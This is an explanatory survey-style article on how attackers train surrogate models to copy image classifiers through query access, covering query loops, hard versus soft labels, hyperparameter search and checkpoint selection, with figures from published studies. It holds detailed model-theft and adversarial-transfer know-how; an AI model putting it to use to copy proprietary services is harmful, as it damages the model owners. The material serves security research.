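# How Surrogate Models Are Trained in Model Extraction Attacks

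## How a surrogate model is trained from another model's answers

In a model extraction attack, an attacker tries to copy a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and collecting its outputs. The attacker can use the model as any customer would but cannot look inside it, because it sits on a company's server or in a sealed device. The model under attack is the target model, and the network the attacker trains on its answers is the surrogate model. Papers also call the target a victim, secret model or oracle, and the surrogate a substitute, student, thief or knockoff.

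Some models can be copied without training a surrogate. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature plus a constant. Each probability that the target returns gives one linear equation, so with *d* features, *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for the weights and the constant. Deep networks are much harder to solve this way, so attackers usually train a new network on labels from the target. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which cover attacks on image classifiers, so much of what researchers know about surrogate training comes from images.

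### What the attacker has and wants

With query access, the attacker can submit any input and receive the target's output. The output may be a hard label (the top class alone) or a soft label (the full list of class probabilities). The attacker also has some unlabelled inputs, such as photographs from the web. Because services charge for queries and limit them, the attacker has a query budget, the largest number of inputs they may send. The cost can be small. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, put it at about 30 dollars for a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service.

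The attacker's motive determines what counts as success. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the target's job without the cost of building one, and doesn't need it to reproduce the target's mistakes. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a model that closely imitates the target, including its mistakes, to prepare another attack, such as working out whether a particular record was in the target's training data.

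An attacker can also use the surrogate to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the model gives a different answer. The standard methods for making them require access to the model's internals. The attacker has that access for the surrogate, so they craft the examples on it and then try them on the target.

### Some terms from machine learning

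A neural network computes its output from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Initialisation sets their starting values, usually at random. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels, and training adjusts the weights to make it small. In the notation of *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), slightly adapted, the attacker who has queried the target *f* on *m* inputs looks for surrogate weights

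$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), \hat{f}_{\theta}(x_i)\big)$$

where $\hat{f}_{\theta}$ is the surrogate and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The only difference from ordinary training is that the label is the target's answer and not the truth.

Training works through the inputs in small groups, called batches, and changes the weights a little after each batch. An epoch is one pass through all the training inputs. With 6,400 inputs and batches of 128, the weights change 50 times per epoch.

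Overfitting happens when a network learns the peculiarities of its training inputs and does worse on new ones. To detect it, practitioners divide their data into three splits. They train the weights on the training split, use the validation split to choose settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and keep the test split for the final score. In an extraction attack, the validation labels also come from the target, so obtaining them uses queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting these in the query budget.

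### The loop of querying and training

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, wrote down a general procedure that covers most attacks of this kind:

1. Collect some starting samples, query the target on them and store the answers.
2. Choose an architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) and training settings, then train a surrogate on the stored pairs.
3. Use the surrogate to choose or create new inputs.
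4. Query the target on these and add the answers to the store.
5. Train the surrogate again on the enlarged store, and return to step 3 until the budget or the planned number of rounds runs out.

A round is one pass of choosing inputs, querying and training.

An early and much-copied case is the attack of Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned hard labels only. For starting samples they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad. After training a surrogate on the answers, they computed, for each stored image, how each pixel affects the surrogate's score for the class that the target had assigned. They then shifted every pixel by a fixed step in the direction of that effect:

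$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_{\hat{f}}(x)[f(x)]\big)$$

Here $J_{\hat{f}}(x)[f(x)]$ holds each pixel's effect on the surrogate's output, sgn keeps only the signs of those effects, and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The purpose is to concentrate queries where the output is changing, since examples there most help the surrogate learn the target's class boundaries.

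Each round doubles the store, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400. The surrogate's accuracy on real test digits rose from 18.70% after the starting samples to 67.00% at the end. With 150 genuine test digits as starting samples it rose from 24.86% to 81.20%, though not smoothly: it slipped from 80.36% to 79.18% between the fourth and fifth rounds. (The paper calls a round a "substitute training epoch", which invites confusion, because each one contains ten ordinary epochs.)

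The number of queries grows quickly when each round doubles the stored inputs. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), which tests targets whose units communicate in discrete pulses, allows 102,400 queries, and an attack that starts with 100 samples reaches that limit after ten rounds of doubling. Papernot and colleagues proposed extending only a limited number of randomly chosen stored inputs after the first few rounds. With 100 starting samples, three rounds of doubling followed by three rounds that each add 400 inputs take 2,000 queries in total, compared with 6,400 for six rounds of doubling.

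An attacker with plenty of unlabelled data can choose inputs instead of making them. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) describe such an attack, better known as ActiveThief, in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker runs the current surrogate over a large pool of images, which uses no queries, and picks the next images to send based on its outputs. One selection rule picks the images about which the surrogate is least certain. Another adds variety by picking images whose outputs are far from those of the images already sent. A third picks images that the surrogate would classify differently after a very small change. With a budget of 20,000 queries over ten rounds, the attack uses 4,000 for validation, 2,000 for random starting samples and 1,400 in each round.

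### Attacks that query once

In a one-shot attack, the attacker skips the loop, sending every query first and then training one surrogate on the answers. The basic form of Orekondy and colleagues' attack does this with images drawn at random from a large collection. One-shot attacks are simpler and take much less computing time. Training a surrogate between queries is useful only if the attacker uses it to choose later inputs.

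Pal and colleagues measured how much the loop helps by comparing a single batch of random images with their selection rules, using the same number of queries. With 30,000 queries against a classifier of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, random images gave a surrogate that matched the target on 71.57% of test inputs, and the best rule raised this to 83.38%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 76.82% and 78.36%. The Fashion-MNIST gap is hard to dismiss, but the CIFAR-10 gap is small enough to be noise. Scores varied by about that much elsewhere in the results: under one rule, the Fashion-MNIST score fell from 81.21% to 79.46% when the number of queries rose from 20,000 to 25,000.

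### Accuracy, agreement and transferability

Each of the attacker's three aims has a corresponding score. Let *f* be the target, $\hat{f}$ the surrogate, *N* the number of test inputs, and $y_i$ the true label of test input $x_i$. The notation $|\{i : \dots\}|$ means the number of test inputs that satisfy the condition after the colon.

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\}|}{N}$$

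$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\}|}{N}$$

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{|\{j : f(x'_j) \neq f(x_j)\}|}{M}$$

In the last formula, $x'_1, \dots, x'_M$ are altered inputs that already fool the surrogate. Many papers call agreement "fidelity", but Tramèr and colleagues call it "extraction accuracy", a term that is easy to misread.

Suppose a target sorts ten test pictures into cats and dogs, and two attackers have each trained a surrogate.

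| Test picture | Truth | Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 8 | dog | dog | cat | dog |
| 9 | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| 10 | dog | cat | cat | dog |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| **Agreement with target** | | | 90% | 80% |

Surrogate A gives the same wrong answers as the target on pictures 9 and 10 and makes one other error. Surrogate B makes no errors, so it disagrees with the target on those two pictures. A thief would prefer B, while an attacker who wants a faithful imitation would prefer A. Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often two models agree. If a target is right on 80% of inputs and a surrogate on 70%, they could agree on anywhere from 50% to 90% of inputs.

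An attacker can estimate how often a surrogate agrees with its target by querying both models on the same inputs, without knowing the true labels. The agreement rate depends on which inputs are used. One surrogate decision tree that Tramèr and colleagues extracted matched its target on 92.45% of test data but on 86.40% of inputs drawn uniformly at random.

Transferability is the hardest of these scores to compare because it depends on how strongly the attacker alters the inputs. In one experiment by Papernot and colleagues, it was 22.35% when each pixel could change by 0.25 and 85.22% when it could change by 0.5. Oliynyk and colleagues found that this limit ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across twelve papers, which makes the papers' transferability figures nearly useless for ranking attacks. Higher accuracy does not guarantee higher transferability. Against a traffic-sign classifier, adversarial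 examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

### Where the queries come from

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the data that the attacker can draw on:

- *Original* data come from the same distribution as the target's training data.
- *Same-domain* data ("problem-domain" in their terms) show the same sort of thing but come from elsewhere, such as American street crossings for a target trained on European ones.
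- *Other-domain* data have nothing to do with the task, such as general photographs sent to a digit classifier.
- *Synthetic* data are artificial inputs in an attack that trains the surrogate on no real data at all ("data-free").

Researchers don't always agree on how to classify the attacker's data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives 60% of each dataset to the target and 20% to the attacker, keeping the rest for testing. Oliynyk and colleagues would call the attacker's share original data, but some researchers reserve that term for the exact examples the target trained on. Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks that use real images to build a generator of artificial ones, then train the surrogate only on the artificial ones.

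The choice of query images strongly affects how closely the surrogate matches the target. Pal and colleagues sent 100,000 images of random noise to their CIFAR-10 target, and the resulting surrogate agreed with the target 10.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. With 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, agreement was 81.57%. The target had overwhelmingly labelled the noise as frogs, so the surrogate saw very few examples of the other classes. Later attacks that use synthetic inputs train a second network to generate better ones, usually with millions of queries.

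*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) concludes from this dependence that reported success mostly reflects the data the attacker already holds. A control experiment by Jagielski and colleagues lends this some support. They trained the same network twice on a tenth of ImageNet, once with the dataset's own labels and once with soft labels from a target trained on a billion images. The true class was among the network's top five guesses 83.50% of the time with the dataset's labels and 84.81% with the target's, a gain of 1.3 points. But an attacker with only unlabelled photographs would have to pay people to label about 130,000 of them. The paper's argument is weaker still for attacks that use data from another domain. Pal and colleagues reached 98.18% agreement with a digit classifier by sending it ImageNet photographs, which human annotators could not have meaningfully labelled as digits.

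### What the loop leaves open

In Juuti and colleagues' pseudocode, each training run takes up a single line. Whoever implements that line has to decide:

- whether to use hard or soft labels, and which loss;
- the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size and the number of epochs;
- whether to spend part of the budget on a validation split, and whether to stop early once the score on it stalls;
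- which checkpoint to keep;
- the surrogate's architecture, and whether its first weights are random or come from a network already trained on other data;
- whether to train from scratch in every round, as Papernot and colleagues did, or to continue from the previous round's weights (a warm start), as in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*;
- how often to repeat the attack with a new random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights and the order of the batches.

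## Labels, loss functions and hyperparameters

An attacker's choice of labels depends first on what the service returns. An attacker can always convert soft labels (class probabilities) to hard ones (the top class alone), but can't do the reverse. The reported benefit of soft labels over hard ones varies widely across published attacks.

### Cross-entropy on hard and soft labels

Attackers usually train a surrogate classifier with cross-entropy, a loss that compares a label with the surrogate's list of class probabilities:

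$$H\big(y, \hat{f}(x)\big) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \hat{f}(x)_k$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, $y_k$ is the label's value for class *k*, and $\hat{f}(x)_k$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to that class. With a soft label, *y* is the target's list of probabilities, *f(x)*. With a hard label, *y* is 1 for the target's top class *c* and 0 for every other class, so only the term for *c* remains and the loss is $-\log \hat{f}(x)_c$.

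Suppose that, given a picture, a target returns 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The table gives the loss of three surrogates on that picture, using natural logarithms.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Loss on hard label | Loss on soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Surrogate 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.357 | 0.746 |
| Surrogate 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 1.068 |
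| Surrogate 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.396 |

Surrogate 1 is an exact copy, and surrogate 2 has dog and truck the wrong way round, yet their losses on the hard label are identical. Surrogate 3 is far more confident than the target and has the lowest hard-label loss of all. On the soft label the exact copy comes first and the overconfident surrogate last. (Even the exact copy has a soft-label loss of 0.746, the lowest possible value for this target output, so loss values from the two kinds of training aren't comparable.)

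Hard and soft labels also produce different weight updates. Training pushes the surrogate's raw score for each class in proportion to $y_k - \hat{f}(x)_k$. For surrogate 2, the hard label gives a push of +0.30 for cat, −0.05 for dog and −0.25 for truck. This lowers the dog score, although the target assigns dog a higher probability than the surrogate does. The soft label gives a push of 0 for cat, +0.20 for dog and −0.20 for truck.

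Training one network on another's probabilities is called knowledge distillation, an older technique that engineers use to compress a large model into a small one. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents an attack for hard labels, attributes distillation's success to the similarities between classes that the probabilities show. In the example, the probabilities show that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck, but a hard label leaves this out.

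When a target is very confident, the smaller probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Distillation can increase them with a temperature *T*. The attacker raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the list to sum to 1. Jagielski and colleagues chose *T* = 1.5 after a random search. At that temperature, the example label of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 becomes roughly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

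The attacker may not need the target's full list of probabilities. In their ImageNet experiment, Jagielski and colleagues also tried a target that returned only the five highest of its 1,000 probabilities. The surrogate's top five guesses then included the true class 85.00% of the time, compared with 84.81% when the target returned the full list.

### How much soft labels help

*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), a later paper on the same attack, compared hard labels with probabilities using a budget of 10,000 queries over ten rounds. Probabilities raised agreement from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, agreement was already 95.80% with hard labels and rose to 98.61%.

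With hard labels, the best surrogate reached 77.41% on CIFAR-10 after 25,000 queries and 86.71% on GTSRB after 30,000. Using probabilities instead therefore helped about as much as making two and a half to three times as many queries.

Juuti and colleagues found almost no such benefit when they trained surrogates on 5 to 50 genuine images per class from MNIST and GTSRB. Probabilities improved agreement by 0 to 3 percentage points. They did improve the transferability of adversarial examples, both targeted ones, which must produce one particular wrong class, and non-targeted ones, which may produce any wrong class. With 50 images per class, targeted transferability rose from 16% to 20% on MNIST and from 25% to 35% on GTSRB. Non-targeted transferability rose from 48% to 65% on MNIST. On GTSRB it was already above 90% with hard labels, and probabilities added at most 4 points.

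Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Only about a quarter tried both kinds of label, and every paper that compared them got better surrogates from probabilities, though the size of the gain varied widely. The table below covers attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and includes only pairs of results with the same reported number of queries. The figures come from the review, except for Pal and colleagues' attack, where they are Pal and colleagues' own. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, reproduced Orekondy and colleagues' one-shot attack. InverseNet reconstructs images resembling the target's training data. ES Attack, Dual Student Networks and the attack by Sanyal and colleagues all use synthetic images.

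| Attack | Queries | Score | Probabilities | Hard labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atli and colleagues | 100,000 | accuracy | 88.20% | 53.60% | 34.60 |
| Pal and colleagues | 10,000 | agreement | 77.29% | 64.20% | 13.09 |
| Dual Student Networks | 20 million | accuracy | 91.34% | 78.72% | 12.62 |
| ES Attack | over 1 million | accuracy | 80.79% | 69.64% | 11.15 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 8 million | accuracy | 91.24% | 84.51% | 6.73 |
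| InverseNet | 10,000 | agreement | 77.80% | 75.40% | 2.40 |

Pal and colleagues gained 14 points on GTSRB, while Juuti and colleagues gained at most 3 on the same dataset. The two groups scored agreement between surrogate and target differently. Juuti and colleagues used a macro-averaged F-score, which is calculated for each class and then averaged, so rare signs count as much as common ones. This could make a gain look somewhat larger or smaller, but it seems unlikely to explain the difference between 14 points and 3.

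The number of queries also differed. Fifty images per class is 500 digits or 2,150 signs, well short of 10,000. The benefit of probabilities was larger at 10,000 queries, although one would expect it to be smaller, since a large number of hard labels should make up for some of the missing probabilities.

A soft label, unlike a hard one, gives the surrogate a different value to match for each wrong class. Pal and colleagues attribute their gain to the soft label providing a signal for every output, but that can't be quite right, because a hard label also moves every output, as the truck example showed. How much the different values matter should depend on how evenly the target spreads its probability, so the query images are the most likely explanation.

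Juuti and colleagues sent real digits and traffic signs as queries. A classifier that is right about 95% of the time on such signs will usually be close to certain, so the soft label is nearly the same as the hard one. Pal and colleagues sent ImageNet photographs. A traffic-sign classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of a dog and may spread its probability over several signs, in which case a hard label discards most of the information in the output. The table fits this explanation fairly well. The smallest gain belongs to InverseNet, whose reconstructed images are meant to look like the target's training data, and the larger gains come from attacks with unrelated or synthetic images, but the attacks also differ in many other ways. A controlled test would compare hard and soft labels on traffic signs and on unrelated photographs, using the same target and training settings throughout.

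The same explanation could apply to why transferability improved when agreement barely did. Agreement depends only on the top class, but to push an image across a class boundary, the attacker has to know which boundary is closest. The second- and third-highest probabilities are a good indication of this.

Training settings probably also account for some of the spread. Atli and colleagues' hard-label surrogate reached only 53.60% accuracy, while Pal and colleagues' had reached 81.57% agreement with the same number of ImageNet photographs. The scores and the targets differ, but a 28-point gap is too large for those differences to explain. Something else in the reproduction must have held the hard-label surrogate back, so 34.60 points is a poor estimate of how much training on probabilities helps.

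Other training choices can matter more than the label type. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues used only hard labels and tuned their training settings. With 10,000 generated images as queries, their surrogate agreed with a CIFAR-10 target on 78.55% of test images, slightly more than Pal and colleagues achieved with probabilities. However, their surrogate started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the result isn't due to tuning alone.

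### Training on inputs the attacker never queried

An attacker often has many more inputs than their query budget allows them to send to the target model. Semi-supervised training also uses the unsent inputs, by combining the usual loss on labelled inputs with a second loss that doesn't require the target's outputs.

Jagielski and colleagues tried two versions. The first adds a small puzzle. The surrogate gets a second set of outputs, and for each unlabelled image it has to work out whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The attacker did the turning and so knows the answer. The extra loss, in slightly adapted notation, is

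$$L_R = \frac{1}{4N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{4} H\big(j, \hat{r}_{\theta}(R_j(x_i))\big)$$

where *N* is the number of unlabelled images, $R_j$ is the *j*th rotation and $\hat{r}_{\theta}$ gives the surrogate's probabilities for the four rotations. Solving the puzzle requires some grasp of what objects look like, and the classifier shares most of its layers with the rotation predictor.

The surrogates were trained on ImageNet, with a tenth of the images labelled by the target and the rest used without labels. The rotation loss raised a 200-layer surrogate's agreement with the target on the top five classes from 86.36% to 88.16%. For a 50-layer surrogate, agreement rose only from 84.18% to 84.73%.

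The second version, MixMatch, had a much larger effect. It uses the partly trained network's predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled images, and combines them with altered copies of the images and measures against overfitting. Jagielski and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house number photos. The table shows the surrogate's agreement with the target.

| Target | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
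|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | labelled images only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | labelled images only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

MixMatch with 250 queries outperformed ordinary training with 4,000. However, the attacker in this experiment already had all of the target's training images (73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) and lacked only the labels, an advantage few real attackers would have.

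Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, tried something similar with less convenient data. Their attacker trains five surrogates of different architectures on hard labels and takes a majority vote. Out of a budget of 30,000 queries, 3,000 go to validation and 27,000 to training, all ImageNet photographs. Once the budget has run out, the attacker turns to the million or so photographs still unqueried:

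1. Run all five surrogates on each photograph and on a slightly altered copy, such as its mirror image.
2. Discard the photograph if more than one surrogate changes its answer.
3. Keep it only if all five give the same class to the original, each with a probability of at least 0.9.
4. Use that class as the photograph's label, keeping at most 100 photographs per class.
5. Distort the selected photographs strongly and continue training the surrogates on them together with the queried ones.

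The last step minimizes the loss on queried photographs plus λ times the loss on self-labelled ones. The learning rate drops from the earlier 0.01 or 0.02 to 0.002 so that the surrogates don't lose what they learned from the target.

Jindal and colleagues ran the attack with two rules for choosing queries, and the results were mixed. The extra training improved agreement by 0.65 and 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, and by almost 2 points under both rules on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, agreement fell by 1.89 and 2.32 points. On a set of 200 bird species, it rose by 0.51 points under one rule and fell by 2.88 under the other. They attribute the drops to class imbalance. The surrogates are confident about a few classes, so most of the new images come from those classes, and the surrogates get worse at the rest.

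These gains are probably so much smaller than MixMatch's for two further reasons. The surrogates already had 27,000 labels, and they have the least left to learn from photographs on which five models confidently agree. The images were also unrelated to the target's task. A house number has a correct digit, and a target that is right 97% of the time will nearly always return it, so a surrogate that learns to group similar digits will also predict the target's answers. But a CIFAR-10 classifier's answer for a photograph of a teapot is more or less arbitrary, so grouping similar teapots may do little to help predict it.

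### Three ways to set the learning rate and the number of epochs

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, that the attacker fixes before training. Juuti and colleagues studied these two most closely and describe three ways of choosing them.

The simplest way to choose hyperparameters is to use a rule of thumb. Papernot and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and 10 epochs in every round, to save time and avoid overfitting. The attacker can also copy the target's settings, if they know them from an insider or can infer them with a separate attack. Juuti and colleagues trained their targets for 100 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.001. The third way is to search for good settings on the labelled starting samples.

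When the set of labelled inputs doubles each round, a fixed number of epochs can be far too few in the first round and adequate in the last. With batches of 50, for example, ten epochs over 100 images make 20 weight updates, which is very little training for a network with random initial weights. Ten epochs over 102,400 images make 20,480 updates.

Copying the target's settings has a related weakness, because the settings used to train the MNIST targets on about 54,000 images may not suit a surrogate trained on 100.

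### The search, step by step

Juuti and colleagues search over learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and training lengths from 10 to 320 epochs. Both scales are logarithmic, so going from 10 to 20 epochs is the same size step as going from 160 to 320. They evaluate each pair of settings by five-fold cross-validation. The attacker divides the labelled starting samples into five equal parts, trains a new network on four of them and tests it on the fifth. The attacker repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the five accuracies.

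The search tries 30 pairs of settings:

1. The first 4 are the corners of the range, which combine the lowest and highest learning rates with the smallest and largest numbers of epochs.
2. The next 11 are random.
3. For the last 15, the attacker fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that estimates the accuracy of untried settings and how uncertain each estimate is. The attacker tries the settings for which the estimate plus one standard deviation is highest, then refits the model with the new result.

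The third step makes the search Bayesian. Adding the standard deviation steers the search towards both settings that look good and settings whose performance is still uncertain. The attacker trains five networks for each of thirty pairs, or 150 training runs in total, and uses the best pair for the rest of the attack.

Cross-validation takes computing time but no extra queries, because every starting sample serves for both training and testing. A separate validation set requires additional labels from the target. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues chose their settings on 5,000 validation images and did not count these in the query budget. An attacker who did the same with a nominal budget of 1,000 queries would need 6,000 labels from the target.

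However, cross-validation on so few samples is noisy. With ten starting samples for each of ten digits, each network trains on 80 images, and the average accuracy is calculated from 100 test predictions. If the true accuracy is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points. That's good enough to reject bad settings but not to pick the best of several good ones. The search also finds settings that suit 80 images, but the attacker then applies them to a training set that may grow a thousandfold.

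### What the search achieved

The surrogate's performance before any synthetic queries is the fairest measure of the search, because the attackers then have identical data. The table shows results with ten starting samples per class, first before any synthetic queries and then after about 100,000 queries, with the same method of making new inputs. Targeted transferability is in brackets.

| Data | Settings | MNIST agreement | GTSRB agreement |
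|---|---|---|---|
| Starting samples only | rule of thumb | 40.0% (1.2%) | 4.8% (2.4%) |
| Starting samples only | search | 82.9% (6.5%) | 32.0% (16.9%) |
| About 100,000 queries | rule of thumb | 95.1% (10.6%) | 16.9% (41.1%) |
| About 100,000 queries | search | 96.0% (28.3%) | 39.6% (59.3%) |

Better training more than doubled agreement on MNIST without extra queries, and raised it more than sixfold on GTSRB. At this stage, copying the target's settings gave lower agreement and transferability than searching for settings.

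By the end of the attack on MNIST, with 102,400 queries, the search's advantage in agreement had almost disappeared. Juuti and colleagues attribute this to the volume of synthetic samples. The growing number of weight updates per round may also have helped the rule of thumb catch up. The search still gave higher transferability, at 28.3% compared with 10.6% for the rule of thumb.

The convergence in agreement seems to be particular to MNIST. On GTSRB, agreement was still 22.7 points higher with the search after about 110,000 queries. The paper's headline result is a 46-point improvement in agreement over Papernot and colleagues' attack on GTSRB, from 16.9% to 62.5%. The better attack used both new training settings and a new way of making inputs, by randomly shifting the colours of images. The new settings alone reached 39.6%, so about half of the improvement came from training.

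On MNIST, the attack with the rule of thumb took 4.5 minutes on average, not counting network delays. Copying the target's settings took 18 minutes, and the search took 26. Copying involves no search but still took four times as long as the rule of thumb, so much of the extra time probably went into longer training in each round. Even 26 minutes is a small burden compared with making 102,400 queries.

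### Dropout and weight penalties

Juuti and colleagues ran their search with dropout, which complicates its comparison with the rule of thumb. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each weight update, which reduces overfitting by keeping the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. From the seventh round on, transferability on MNIST rose steeply with the search but not with the other settings. They checked and found that dropout caused the rise. They suspect that the other surrogates were overfitting the large store of synthetic samples.

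So part of the lasting gain in transferability comes from dropout, not from the choice of learning rate and epochs. An attacker could presumably get some of the benefit by adding dropout to Papernot and colleagues' settings, without searching for hyperparameters.

Weight penalties, also known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, are another common defence against overfitting. The attacker adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss:

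$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Large weights let a network's output change sharply to fit single training examples, and a penalty on them discourages this. Pal and colleagues used a penalty rate of 0.001 and dropout, which switched off 10% of units, or 20% for CIFAR-10. Jindal and colleagues set their weight decay to zero.

Published attacks differ just as much in their other settings. In the table, SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of updating weights batch by batch. Momentum adds part of the previous update to the next, and Adam is a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

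| Attack | Method | Learning rate | Epochs per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | SGD, momentum 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Atli and colleagues | SGD | 0.01, divided by 10 every 60 epochs | 100 |
| Jindal and colleagues | SGD, momentum 0.9 | 0.01 or 0.02, divided by 10 every 30 epochs | 200 |
| Pal and colleagues | Adam | default | up to 1,000, with early stopping |

The number of epochs varies a hundredfold, so a difference between two attacks' scores may come as much from training as from how they choose queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend testing the effect of every new attack parameter separately. Testing dropout and weight penalties in the final training run requires no further queries, because the researcher can retrain on the stored answers.

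## Early stopping and checkpoint selection

Training a surrogate for longer doesn't always improve it. After enough epochs the network may start to overfit, and even before then its score on new inputs rises and falls from one epoch to the next. An attacker therefore has to decide when to end each training run and which checkpoint to keep. If the attack has several rounds, they also have to decide when to stop querying the target.

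An attacker can decide independently when to end a training run, which checkpoint to keep, and when to stop querying the target model, though these decisions are easy to confuse. They can train for a fixed 200 epochs and then go back to the weights from epoch 60, or end every run early and still query for ten more rounds. Ending a run early saves computing time, choosing a checkpoint determines which surrogate the attacker gets, and only stopping the queries reduces the number of queries used.

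### How ActiveThief trains each surrogate

Pal and colleagues describe the procedure for their attack, ActiveThief, in unusual detail. Each training run goes as follows:

1. Start from random weights, the same ones in every round.
2. Train with Adam at its default settings, including a learning rate of 0.001, in batches of 150 images or 50 texts.
3. After every epoch, test the surrogate on the validation split and record its F1, a score that combines two kinds of error.
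4. End the run after 100 epochs without improvement for images, or 20 for text, and after 1,000 epochs at the latest.
5. Keep the weights from the epoch with the highest F1 as that round's surrogate.

Pal and colleagues don't specify which score has to improve in step 4. F1 is the natural reading, but some training software uses validation loss by default. A few very confident mistakes add a lot to the loss, so it can start to rise while F1 is still improving, and stopping based on the loss could end a run before F1 peaks.

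The validation split takes 20% of the query budget *B* and the starting samples take 10%. The attacker spreads the rest evenly over *N* rounds, so the number of new queries per round is

$$k = \frac{0.8B - 0.1B}{N} = \frac{0.7B}{N}$$

With 20,000 queries and ten rounds, this gives 1,400.

| Stage | Queries in this stage | Total queries so far | Labels available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation split | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
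| Starting samples | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Round 1 | 1,400 | 7,400 | 3,400 |
| Rounds 2 to 10 | 1,400 each | 20,000 | 16,000 |

The attacker trains eleven surrogates, one on the starting samples and one after each of the ten rounds. In the later version of the paper, Pal and colleagues plot agreement starting at 6,000 queries, which confirms that they count the validation labels in the budget.

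A patience of 100 epochs means much more training at the end of the attack than at the start. The first run makes 14 weight updates per epoch and the last makes 107, so the attacker waits for 1,400 updates without improvement before stopping the first run and 10,700 before stopping the last. The eleven training sets add up to 99,000 images, compared with 16,000 for a one-shot attack. If every run lasted the same number of epochs, the loop would take about six times as much computing as the one-shot attack.

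The validation split also leaves fewer labels for training, and the published results allow a rough estimate of how much this lowers agreement. With a budget of 25,000 queries, the attack trains on 20,000 labels, as many as an attacker with 20,000 queries and no validation split would have. Across four image datasets, raising the budget from 20,000 to 25,000 increased agreement by 1.6 to 4.0 points when the attacker chose images at random. With the rule that combines variety and closeness to a class boundary, the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.1. So the split seems to lower agreement by a few points at most. Measuring its benefit would require running the same attack with a fixed number of epochs, which Pal and colleagues did not do.

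### Patience on a short example

Suppose an attacker sets a patience of 3 epochs and gets the validation scores below. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns show what would have happened if training had continued.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation F1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
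| Epochs since best score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

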